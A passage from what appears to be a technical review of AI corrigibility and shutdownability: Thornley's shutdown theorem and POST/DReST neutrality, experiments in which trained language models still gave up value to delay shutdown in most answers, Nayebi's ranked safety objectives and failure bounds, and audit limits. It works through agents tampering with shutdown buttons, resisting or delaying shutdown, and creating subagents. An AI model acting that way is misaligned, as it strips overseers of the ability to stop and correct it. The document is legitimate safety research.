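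Designers might not want agents that meet these assumptions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. An agent that uses ranges of probability when it lacks the evidence for exact ones may also refuse free information. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable in general, so real agents will at best approximate it. Neth argues that if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, however small, there is some situation in which it should reject free information.

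One reply is that designers should avoid building agents averse to risk or ambiguity. Neth considers this reasonable but sees a drawback, since many people have these attitudes and may want their agents to share them. The point about updating is harder to answer, but it shows only that deference fails in at least one situation, not that it fails often. A small chance of error is most likely to matter when the agent gains little by asking.

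Even an agent that values learning may misunderstand the answer. Neth considers a noisy channel that sometimes turns a yes into a no, or the reverse. In the hotel example with utilities from −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41x if the assistant mishears a fraction x of answers, so booking without asking is better once x exceeds about 1.2%. With utilities from −40 to 60, asking remains better until the assistant mishears about 31% of answers.

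### After learning is complete

An agent has less reason to defer to people as it gets better at learning what they want. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Milli and colleagues prove that as an agent's estimate of a person's preferences converges on the truth, the agent ends up following only optimal orders.

This can happen quickly. Suppose the agent in the ±10 example starts at p = 0.6 and the person errs 10% of the time. If the agent asks and the person approves, the agent's probability that the action is good rises to 93%. It would now ask only someone who erred less than 7% of the time, so the next time it considers this action, it goes ahead without asking.

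Defenders can reply that an agent with the right preferences disobeys a person only when the person is mistaken, and that the person would want it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an agent that knows someone's preferences perfectly may still need correction because it may lack important facts that the person has.

This reply is much weaker for an agent whose model is wrong. Suppose a booking assistant models a person's preferences using price and location but not noise. With more bookings, it becomes more confident about how much the person cares about price and location. When the person refuses a cheap, central and noisy hotel, the assistant can only treat the refusal as a mistake. If it also estimates how often the person errs, each such refusal raises that estimate. More data therefore makes the assistant less willing to defer, even though it has not learned that the person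 minds noise.

Including more features would help, as Milli and colleagues suggest, but Carey points out that no agent can reason over every possible world and every possible set of values. Designers could also keep the agent artificially uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value the agent provides, especially when it has more actions to choose from. In the ±10 example, an agent that uses a probability of 0.6 when the correct one is 0.95 will wait for a person who errs 20% of the time. Waiting is worth 7.5 on average, while acting would have been worth 9.

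## Agents with no preference about how long they run

Exact compensation makes an agent indifferent to shutdown by giving stopping and continuing equal scores, so a small error in either score removes the indifference. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between a short run and a long one, a design that does not depend on keeping two scores equal. He is responding to a theorem he published in 2024, which shows that weak conditions are enough to make an agent interfere with its shutdown button.

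### Thornley's theorem

In the theorem, as Thorstad restates it, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely. It has preferences over outcomes and over lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Thornley makes six assumptions:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
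3. It prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it likes better.
4. It doesn't mind how probability is divided among outcomes when it is indifferent between them.
5. It plans backwards, by predicting its later choices and using the predictions to choose now.
6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Suppose the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one. Leaving the button alone carries a 30% chance of a press, and tampering lowers this to 1%. The agent judges both actions by the lotteries they lead to (assumption 5), and the tampering itself doesn't count against an action (assumption 6). It therefore tampers, because it prefers the lottery with the smaller chance of a press (assumption 3). With the opposite preference, it presses the button. Even a slight preference is enough to make it do one or the other. An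 agent that also measures its preferences in points will give up points to act on them. The agent in the running example would give up as many as 3 to disable the button.

This result does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes. But according to Benavoli and colleagues' summary, Thornley also proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) compares the exceptions to a knife edge. An agent that is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one will prefer the long one if it is improved slightly.

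Thorstad's objection that a shutdown request carries information affects the theorem in two places. A request made before the agent chooses may reverse its preference. An agent that respects people's wishes will also violate assumption 6, because it will mind having tampered with the button after a request, even if what happens afterwards is the same.

Thornley agrees that designers should try to build agents that do what people want, or that at least dislike resisting shutdown, but doubts that training will reliably produce either. The specification and learning gaps make both hard to achieve, and nobody can yet check what an agent has learned. What counts as resistance also depends on human preferences, since manipulating a user to avoid shutdown is resistance but satisfying the user to avoid it is not.

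Thorstad answers that an agent that doesn't do everything people want can still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He and Thornley disagree about how badly training is likely to fail. Thornley offers the new proposal as a third line of defence in case the other two fail. It could therefore be worth having even if Thorstad is probably right, as long as it doesn't make agents much less useful.

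### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that makes up an agent's run, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley wants agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

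Here, "preference" describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

No single scale of value can represent these preferences. Suppose a short run produces 5 paperclips, one long run produces 8, and another long run produces 9. The agent always picks 9 over 8, but it chooses at random between 5 and 8 and between 5 and 9. On a single scale, the short run would have to be equal in value to both long runs, which is impossible because one long run is better than the other. Economists call such preferences incomplete. Thornley gives the example of someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but can't choose between pistachio and either one. A large enough improvement to one flavor would make that person choose it, but no improvement to a run would make a POST agent prefer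 it to a run of a different length.

The condition doesn't restrict what the agent wants within a given run length. An agent that cares only about paperclips can satisfy it, so the specification gap doesn't affect the condition.

A well-known weakness of incomplete preferences is that someone can offer the agent a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. A capable agent might complete its preferences to avoid this. Thornley replies that the agent can instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but designers only need it to be possible.

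### From random choice to neutrality

Real agents usually affect how long they run by changing the probability of each length, rather than by choosing a length outright. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies neutrality, which roughly means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another. A neutral agent compares two options length by length. It always chooses an option that is better for some length and at least as good for every other.

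Suppose that, in the running example, disabling the button lowers the chance of shutdown from 30% to 1% and costs 1:

- if the agent is off early, it scores 0 after leaving the button alone and −1 after tampering
- if the agent runs on, it scores 10 after leaving the button alone and 9 after tampering

A neutral agent leaves the button alone because doing so is better by 1 in both cases. An agent that maximized expected reward would tamper, since tampering has an expected reward of 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9, compared with 7 for leaving the button alone.

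The neutral agent makes the same choice whether the value of continuing is 10 or 10 million. An error in that value is harmless if it affects both options equally, and the agent needs no compensation matched to the value. Like an agent under Hudson's transformation, it still has to compare the options accurately, and it has to do so for each run length.

The definition of neutrality covers only options that leave the same run lengths possible. It does not cover an action that would make early shutdown strictly impossible, though few real actions could do that.

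### The DReST reward

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always chooses the same trajectory length. A Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so an agent can maximize reward without randomizing. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore use a different reward, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

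The agent plays a series of short episodes in environments that look identical to it. It can't remember which lengths it chose before. In episode i, it receives

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is its score on the task, m is the highest score possible for the length it chose, n is the number of times it has already chosen that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

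The fraction c/m rewards the agent for doing well given its chosen length, without favouring lengths that allow higher scores. The exponent compares how often the agent has chosen that length with an equal share of the earlier episodes. With two lengths and λ at 0.8, an agent that does its task perfectly and has chosen the long run twice faces these rewards in episode 3:

- another long run: 0.8^(2 − 1) = 0.8
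- a short run: 0.8^(0 − 1) = 1.25

Over 32 episodes, an agent that always chooses the long run earns 0.29 per episode on average, while one that tosses a fair coin each time earns 1.10. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it has to vary them at random rather than on a fixed schedule.

Designers may not know m exactly, especially for open-ended tasks. Thornley and colleagues argue that a rough estimate is enough, because the agent will still choose somewhat randomly between lengths. The example supports this. Each time the agent chooses a length, the next reward for that length falls by a fifth, so the penalty for repetition can soon outweigh a 20% error in m. Such an error may make one length somewhat more common, whereas a small error in compensation can give an agent a reason to tamper every time.

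### Neutrality and Usefulness as scores

The experiments measure two things. I write them with capitals, as formal scores, to keep them apart from the neutral behaviour described above.

Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's distribution over lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

When an agent can choose between two run lengths, the entropy of its choices is 1 bit if it chooses each half the time, 0.72 bits if it splits its choices 80–20, and 0 bits if it always chooses the same length.

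Usefulness is the agent's average score as a share of the best possible score for the length it chose:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average score at length l) / (best possible score at length l)

An agent that always does as well as its chosen length allows has a Usefulness of 1, whichever lengths it chooses.

### Gridworld experiments

Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents to collect coins in small gridworlds, where one cell holds a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned to be both Useful and Neutral. But they stored what they learned in tables, so they couldn't apply it to a new gridworld.

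Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated the experiment with neural networks and tested them on gridworlds they had not seen. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each, and compared DReST with a default reward for coins collected. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Agent | Neutrality on unseen gridworlds | Usefulness on unseen gridworlds |
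|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The default agents were more Useful than the DReST agents in the training gridworlds but less Useful in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely. Taking a mixture of run lengths may also have helped the DReST agents, if short runs are easier to complete well.

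An average Neutrality of 0.75 could describe an agent that splits its choices about 79–21 in every gridworld, or one that splits them evenly in three quarters of the gridworlds and always chooses the same length in the rest. The second agent would have a definite preference about shutdown in a quarter of its environments, but the average would not show this.

### Language models

In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported a Neutrality of 0.97 for a small language model trained with DReST. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their language-model results. When the order varies, a model that tends to pick the first option can seem to choose lengths at random. The October 2026 revision of *Towards shutdownable agents* replaces those results with tests of four larger models.

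The new training set has 2,048 prompts. A typical prompt describes a task, such as analysing a dataset, and offers stronger or weaker work with either an early or a late shutdown. DReST trains the model to choose at random between the two options with stronger work. On 500 prompts about unfamiliar kinds of task, Neutrality rose from at most 0.06 with default training to between 0.65 and 0.88, and Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. With eight answers per prompt, a perfectly random model would score only about 0.90 on Neutrality. Almost all of the randomness remained when the options stayed in the same order.

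A harder test is whether this randomness leads to neutral behaviour. In one prompt, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of being shut down early, with a brief that scores 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, with a brief that scores 9. The model can spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The average score rises from 5.10 to 5.50, but a neutral agent would decline because the brief is worse whether the shutdown comes early or late.

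The table shows how often the models took such actions. The low-gain test includes only prompts in which the action raises the average score by 0.25 to 0.6.

| Model | Main test, default training | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, default training | Low-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
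| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST reduced the rate in every model, even though the training prompts never involved probabilities. More randomness alone would push the rates towards 50%, so it can't explain why two models fell below 50% on the low-gain test. The DReST models still took the action in at least 94% of answers when doing so improved the work at a given length.

Even so, all four models gave something up to delay shutdown in most of their answers on the main test. Models with higher Neutrality scores did not behave more neutrally. The model with the highest score, gpt-oss-20b at 0.88, gave something up to delay shutdown in 75% of answers, while Granite, with the lowest at 0.65, did so in 66%. Thornley's proof needs conditions besides POST, and these models may not meet them.

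Ordinary training for high scores after DReST may also bring back the preference for longer runs. Training Qwen with the default reward instead of DReST lowered its Neutrality from 0.23 to 0.03.

Language models are also poor at random choice more generally. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that leading models sample poorly even from simple distributions when prompted to. When asked to write multiple-choice questions, for example, they made "C" the correct answer far too often. DReST trains the proportions directly, which may work better than prompting for them.

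### How near to neutral is near enough

By Thornley's definition, an agent that chooses the longer run 60% of the time has no preference for it, because it still chooses at random. But the 60–40 split might come from a weak preference for longer runs that also affects other choices.

The legal-brief prompt allows a rough calculation, which doesn't come from any of the papers. A late shutdown is worth 6 points more than an early one to an agent that maximizes its average score. The script makes a late shutdown 40 percentage points more likely, so it gains 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points from the longer run and loses 2 at either length. Suppose training leaves the agent with a fraction w of its original preference for the longer run. It then gains 2.4w and uses the script whenever this exceeds the loss:

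| Points lost by delaying shutdown | Agent delays shutdown if it keeps more than this share of its preference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 4.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% |

If training removes 95% of the preference, the agent will not give up 2 points or 0.5 points to delay shutdown, but it will give up 0.1. A test that used only the larger losses would miss the remaining preference. By the same calculation, models that will still give up 2 points in prompts like this one have probably kept most of their original preference.

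Occasional lapses matter too. A neutral agent chooses at random between run lengths but must refuse every delay that would require it to give something up. If it refuses 95% of the time and has 50 independent opportunities to delay, the probability that it delays shutdown at least once is 92%.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents less useful in a way the Usefulness score does not measure. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or press a button to extend the run and collect 100. An agent that always extends the run collects 100 coins, while one that chooses at random averages 50.5. Both have a Usefulness of 1, and the difference in coins can grow without limit as the long run offers more. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that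 not paying affects their chance of going to jail.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from the ordinary idea of being useful. Thornley responds that, outside training, a neutral agent acts like an ordinary maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. Such an agent can still work well if people decide how long it runs. In the legal-brief prompt, neutrality lowers the average score from 5.50 to 5.10, about 7%. The loss would be greater in jobs where the agent has to keep itself running, for example by doing a little maintenance to prevent a crash. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure performance in settings where run length is uncertain.

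### After the order to stop

Hudson objects that these agents treat very small probabilities of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose an agent has been ordered to shut down but has a 0.1% chance of continuing to run. It can use its last minute to hand over its work, which scores 2 if it shuts down and 0 if it survives, or to prepare for tomorrow, which scores 0 if it shuts down and 10 if it survives. Using the real probabilities, the expected score is 1.998 for the handover and 0.01 for the preparation. If the agent ignores these probabilities and weights both outcomes equally, the scores are 1 and 5, so it prepares for tomorrow.

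The agent can complete the handover or neglect it without resisting the shutdown order. Thornley deliberately aims for agents that allow shutdown, a narrower goal than corrigibility. But if the agent controls heavy machinery, neglecting the handover could hurt someone, so neutrality doesn't guarantee caution, the condition that shutting the agent down does no harm.

A POST agent's subagents aren't guaranteed to be obedient either. In the discussion published with *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of the paper's authors concedes that a POST agent would create subagents if this improved its results at every length. The author expects exact copies of the agent to be neutral too, and points out that the agent wouldn't accept worse results to hide its subagents from people who might shut them down. That makes them easier to find, unless the agent can hide them without worsening its results.

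## Ranked objectives and explicit error bounds

A neutral agent allows shutdown, but it may still neglect a handover or mislead people for other reasons. Nayebi gives an agent separate objectives for deferring to people, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, and ranks all of them above its task. He also proves bounds on how often the agent can fail when its objectives and policy are only approximately right. The worked figures below and the checks on the proofs don't come from his paper.

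### The case against a single reward

In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi argued that earlier proposals all combine safety and usefulness into a single utility. Under such a utility, for example, a finite penalty for resisting shutdown can't restrain an agent whose task reward has no upper limit.

His no-go theorem generalizes this argument. It concerns an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards and has two special actions. OFF stops the agent, which then earns nothing. REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward the agent could otherwise earn. Some states are catastrophic for people but give the agent a positive reward.

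The agent will not choose OFF as long as continuing is worth more than 0. It takes REWIRE whenever it can, because the constant reward exceeds anything else it could earn. It passes through a catastrophic state if a large enough reward lies beyond it. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues in every such environment.

The proof supports less than this. Nobody in the model presses a button, so the result about OFF shows only that the agent will not volunteer to stop, and a corrigible agent shouldn't volunteer anyway. The result about REWIRE assumes that the agent evaluates its future by the altered rewards. An agent that evaluated its future by its present objective would gain nothing by altering the rewards. The theorem also doesn't cover Hudson's corrigible agent, which has a single reward function but a discount factor of 0.

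Nayebi's own agent also maximizes a single number, a weighted sum. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi replies that the gaps between the weights make the safety objectives dominate the task reward, which has a fixed limit. This addresses the problem of unlimited task rewards but not REWIRE. If the agent counted altered rewards, a large enough constant would still outweigh everything else in the sum. The new version penalizes changes to the agent's objectives, but that penalty also has a limit, so the protection has to come from hard-coding the objectives, which Nayebi recommends in practice.

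### The five objectives

Nayebi starts from the one-round game of Garber and colleagues, in which the agent can act at once, wait for the person or switch itself off. In his version, acting at once disables the off switch, and the agent can also send the person a message. Five objectives score what happens:

- Deference, U₁: +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
- Switch access, U₂: 0 if the agent's move leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, and down to −1 if it changes that chance.
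- Truthfulness, U₃: +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
- Low impact, U₄: 0 if the agent's move leaves a set of auxiliary goals as achievable as they would have been had it done nothing, and down to −1 if it changes them.
- Task, U₅: the usefulness of the outcome, between −B and B.

The agent maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where each weight α is smaller than the one before it.

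Nayebi's agent, unlike one in the ordinary off-switch game, defers because waiting itself scores highly. With this scoring, Carey's agent with the sign error would stop when told to, as long as its mistaken task scores stayed within the limit B. The disadvantage is that Nayebi's agent waits for approval before every action, even when the person is as unreliable as the toddler in the self-driving car.

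Messages can recover some of the usefulness lost by waiting. In the file-deletion example, always waiting lowered the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. If the agent can say whether its code is legacy or modern, the person permits the deletion only in the two good cases, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

### The gaps between the weights

Nayebi proves that an optimal agent waits, tells the truth and has no impact if the weights satisfy three conditions:

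- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- |c_min| × α₄ > 2Bα₅

Here c_min is the mildest penalty that any impact can incur. Suppose the weights are 4, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.1, B is 1 and c_min is −1, so that every impact incurs the full penalty. The proof compares the lowest total an agent can get while behaving correctly with the highest total it can get while misbehaving:

| Objective | Lowest total with correct behaviour | Highest total with a failure | Margin |
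|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 4 − 2 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | −4 + 2 + 0.1 = −1.9 | 2.8 |
| Truthfulness | 4 + 2 − 1 − 0.1 = 4.9 | 4 − 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Low impact | 4 + 2 − 0.1 = 5.9 | 4 + 2 − 1 + 0.1 = 5.1 | 0.8 |

All three margins are positive, so correcting a failure always raises the total. Switch access needs no margin because, in this game, an agent that waits leaves the switch working.

Because the weights are finite, the agent still trades objectives against one another when it is uncertain. A false statement lowers its total utility by 4, and the task can raise it by at most 0.2, so the agent does not say anything it considers more than 5% likely to be false. Under a strict ranking, no gain in the task could justify any chance of a false statement, so the agent would say only what it was certain of.

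Ranking low impact above the task can also give the agent a reason to discourage approval through its choice of true statements. The agent's impact score includes what happens after the person replies, so it counts the effects of approved actions. If an approved action affects any auxiliary goal, the agent loses 1 and gains at most 0.2 from the task, so it would score higher if the person refused. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that ordinary work doesn't affect, but the objective would then protect against fewer side effects.

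### The bound for a learned objective

Nayebi's Theorem 2 covers an agent that has learned an approximate version of this sum. The bound depends on the policy's control error and on the model error, which is the largest difference between the learned total and the true total over all histories. A history records everything that happened in the game. A failure means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an impact. The theorem states that

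P(failure) ≤ C × (control error + 4 × model error)

where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃, and the margins are:

- deference: Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- truthfulness: Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- low impact: Δ₃ = |c_min| × α₄ − 2Bα₅

Every lie loses the agent at least 2.8, so an agent that lies with probability P falls short of the best policy by at least 2.8P. If its total error is ε, P can't exceed ε/2.8. Adding the limits for all three kinds of failure gives C.

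With the example weights, C is 1/2.8 + 1/2.8 + 1/0.8, or about 1.96. If both errors are 0.01, the agent's failure probability is at most 1.96 × 0.05, or about 10%. Most of this bound comes from the small margin for low impact.

The factor of 4 is larger than it needs to be. Nayebi measures the control error against the true objective, so that error already includes any harm from having learned the wrong one. The proof could therefore leave out the model error, and the bound would be about 2%. But developers can't measure a policy against an objective they don't have. If they measure the control error against the learned objective, the same reasoning gives a factor of 2 and a bound of about 6%. Nayebi's bound is valid under either definition of the control error.

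A model error of 0.01 is also a stricter requirement than it seems, because it applies to the weighted sum. The example weights add up to 9.6, so an error of 0.01 in each objective can produce an error of 0.096 in the total, which raises the bound to 77%. To keep the total within 0.01, the agent must learn each objective to within about 0.001. Multiplying all the weights by 10 doesn't help, because that multiplies both the margins and the errors in the total by 10.

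### Average errors and learned signals

In both the November 2025 revision and the published version, Nayebi's abstract still uses mean-squared error while his theorems use worst-case error. A learned total with a mean-squared error of 0.0001, or a typical error of 0.01, could still be off by 0.32 in the 0.1% of histories where someone tries to shut the agent down. At that error, the theorem's bound is about 2.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

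A weaker assumption would be enough, because the proof uses only the average error over the histories that the agent produces and those that corrected versions of it would produce. A corrected version waits, tells the truth or avoids an impact wherever the agent fails to. If the mean-squared error is 0.0001 over both sets of histories, the 10% bound holds.

Ordinary training data may not match either set. For example, an agent that always bypasses people never produces the histories that follow from waiting, so developers would have to collect them by making it wait. They would also have to measure the error again after further training, because the agent moves towards histories that the learned objective overrates.

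The July 2025 version suggests signals that developers could use to train a language model on each objective. For deference, Nayebi proposes the probability of the model producing a token that ends its output. For truthfulness, he proposes checking the model's claims against retrieved documents, and for low impact, measuring distances between the network's internal states. These signals reintroduce the specification gap. For example, a model could have a high probability of ending its output while a program it started earlier is still running.

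The published version drops these suggestions. Nayebi says the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models and leaves learning the objectives to future work. Neither version includes an experiment.

### Small impacts

The example assumes that every impact incurs the full penalty. Suppose instead that the designers use ten auxiliary goals and an action makes one of them impossible. The average change is 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1, while the task can gain 0.2. The low-impact margin is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

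Reducing the task weight from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the margin positive again, at 0.08. But C rises to about 13.2, and with errors of 0.01 the bound becomes 66%. If the agent is uncertain about the world, an action may change the chance of achieving a goal only very slightly. The mildest penalty can then be arbitrarily close to 0, so no fixed task weight keeps the margin positive.

Nayebi offers two remedies. Designers can round every impact up to the next multiple of a fixed step, or they can ignore impacts below a threshold.

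With a step of 0.5, rounding gives a margin of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. But if the agent estimates an impact of 0.001 where the true impact is 0, it applies a penalty of 0.5. A negligible mistake in the estimate becomes a model error of 0.5, which is far too large for a useful bound.

A threshold of 0.1 would prevent this false alarm. But the penalty for an impact of 0.101 would then be only 0.001, so the margin would disappear just above the threshold. Using both methods prevents false alarms well below the threshold and gives every impact above it a substantial penalty. Near the threshold, a small error in the estimate can still change the penalty from 0 to a whole step.

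### Several rounds

Theorem 3 extends the bound to a game of T rounds with a discount factor γ, in which the agent can also create subagents. The theorem assumes that the subagents inherit the agent's objectives, so it doesn't show that the agent has a reason to make them obedient.

A failure in one round might improve the agent's score in later rounds. To allow for this, Nayebi subtracts the largest possible later gain from each margin:

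ε₀ = 2B_max × γ/(1 − γ)

where B_max is the highest score possible in one round under his estimate. For the example weights, B_max is 9.6 and the smallest margin is 0.8, so the guarantee requires γ to be below 0.04.

According to the July 2025 appendix, suitable weights exist for any γ below 1/3 if c_min is −1. This bound is too high because the weights must stay in the required order. Designers can enlarge the low-impact margin by raising α₄, but the three weights above it must then rise too, which increases B_max. The best weights are close to 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. All three margins are then about 1 and B_max is about 5, so γ must be below 1/11. An agent with a discount factor this low gives a reward two rounds away less than 1% of its full weight.

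Clipping the rewards (limiting their size), which Nayebi recommends for larger values of γ, can't extend the proof to far-sighted agents. If every round's total must lie between −K and K, no margin can exceed 2K. Once γ reaches 1/2, the possible later gain is at least 2K, so no margin can exceed it. The same calculation rules out his suggestion of widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1.

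### Earning points for deference

The problem with far-sighted agents may come from the scoring itself, not only from a weakness of the proof. The agent earns a deference score in every round it waits. The definition assigns 0 to anything other than the agent's three possible moves and doesn't separately specify a score for rounds after shutdown. If a stopped agent scores 0 for deference, shutdown loses it 4 points in each later round.

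With γ at 0.99 and many rounds to come, these points are worth 4 × 99 = 396. Suppose a person will stop the agent in this round with probability 0.3 and will not try again later. If the agent waits, it loses 0.3 × 396, or about 119, on average. If it bypasses the person, it loses at most 11.5: 8 for deference, 2.5 for switch access and 1 for impact. The task reward is too small to change the comparison, so the agent bypasses the person to keep earning points for deference.

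Designers could prevent this by giving a stopped agent the full deference score in every remaining round. This resembles the compensation in utility indifference, but the designers know the amount exactly and don't have to estimate the value of continuing.

This change would also allow a better proof. If the agent can always satisfy its safety objectives in later rounds, whatever it did earlier, a safety failure can gain it only task reward in those rounds. With the example weights, a failure immediately loses at least 1, while the gain in task reward is at most 2Bα₅/(1 − γ) over all rounds. With γ = 0.99, a task weight of 0.001 limits this gain to 0.2 and leaves a margin of 0.8. Designers can find a small enough task weight for any γ below 1, but an agent with a very small task weight may neglect its task if its policy has even a slight control error.

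### How the bound grows

Nayebi's bound for the whole game is

P(any failure) ≤ C_Δ × (control error + 4 × model error/(1 − γ)) × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

where C_Δ is calculated like C, but from the reduced margins. The bound is proportional to the errors, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With the example weights, γ at 0.02 and both errors at 0.01, it is about 17% for one round. For two rounds it exceeds 1. Even with the best weights, each extra round multiplies the bound by about 11 or more.

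The growth comes from measuring the control error at the start of the game, where a failure in the tenth round counts for only γ⁹ as much as an immediate one. So an agent can be very close to optimal overall and still be certain to fail in a late round. If developers could show that the policy is equally close to optimal from every history it reaches, the bound for ten rounds would be only ten times the bound for one.

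The July 2025 proof also contains a mistake that a small change repairs. It subtracts the whole possible later gain from the expected loss, even if the agent rarely fails, but then continues as though it had subtracted this gain multiplied by the probability of failure. The second amount is correct, because the agent and its corrected version behave differently only after a failure.

Theorem 3 also includes a meter for gradual loss of human control, which runs from 0 to 1. Nayebi uses the meter only in the proof, and the agent gets no reward for changing it. If the agent doesn't fail, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ in T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). With λ = 0.9 and T = 10, this bound is about 96%, which is weak. The theorem assumes that expected loss of control never rises, and a standard inequality gives a stronger result from the same assumption. If the meter starts at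 0.1, the probability that it ever reaches 0.9 is at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, however many rounds there are.

### Whether the person benefits

Nayebi combines the one-round bound with vigilance and caution to guarantee that the person benefits. If g is the average task utility when the agent doesn't fail, the person's expected utility is at least

g − (B + g) × P(failure)

With a 10% bound on failure, B at 1 and g at 0.5, this is about 0.35. A positive result is no longer guaranteed once g falls below about 0.11. An agent whose work is only slightly useful therefore has to be more accurate than one whose work is very valuable.

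The corresponding guarantee for several rounds has no practical use. It requires the lowest expected task utility in any situation without a failure to be at least B, but B is also the highest possible utility, so the two must be equal. The permitted error is then 0, so the theorem guarantees a benefit only for an agent that makes no errors and always achieves the highest possible utility.

The proof gives no more than this because it assumes the person might have received utility B in every round by never running the agent. If stopping is worth exactly 0 to the person, the one-round formula applies to the average over all rounds. The person then benefits whenever the probability of any failure is less than g/(B + g).

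### What an audit can establish

The bounds apply to an agent that still has its original objectives. An attacker might overwrite them, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Suppose an agent runs an arbitrary program and misbehaves only when that program finishes. Deciding whether the agent is safe would require deciding whether the program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no general method can solve.

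This result rules out a universal test with no time limit. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, or checking any agent over a fixed number of steps. For these fixed-length checks, Nayebi proposes simulating the agent repeatedly, recording whether it misbehaves, and adding random noise to the results to protect private data.

In the July 2025 appendix, the verifier classifies an agent as safe if the estimated probability of misbehaviour is below 1/4, but the definition of safety requires this probability to be 0. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of a thousand would almost always pass, given enough runs to average out the noise.

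No amount of sampling can show that a probability is exactly 0, but a stricter test can put an upper bound on it. If developers see no failures in about 390 independent runs without added noise, they can be 95% confident that the agent ignores fewer than one request in 130, the limit in the earlier example with a possible harm of 3,000. Every run must include a shutdown request, and the runs must resemble the situations where people will use the agent.

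## What training leaves undetermined

Developers can only audit an agent in situations they can produce. Training is limited in the same way, because it only scores what the agent does in the situations that come up. The bounds so far have treated a learned objective as the right one plus some error. But an agent can make no errors on its training data and still have the wrong objective, because more than one objective may fit that data.

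Suppose designers give the agent in the running example exact compensation for shutdown, and it never has a chance to disable the button during training. An agent that maximizes the whole reward then behaves just like one that ignores the compensation, so the designers can't tell from the training scores which one they have. When the button later comes within reach, the first agent leaves it alone and the second disables it.

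Adding opportunities to tamper would help, but an agent trained with an indifferent reward would learn little from them, because disabling the button lowers its reward only by the amount lost in the act of tampering. If one training situation in 1,000 offers the opportunity and tampering lowers the reward by 1, an agent that always tampers scores 0.001 less on average, out of about 10. If tampering lowers the reward by 0.01, the difference is one part in a million. Habits the agent has learned elsewhere could easily outweigh it.

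### Goal misgeneralization

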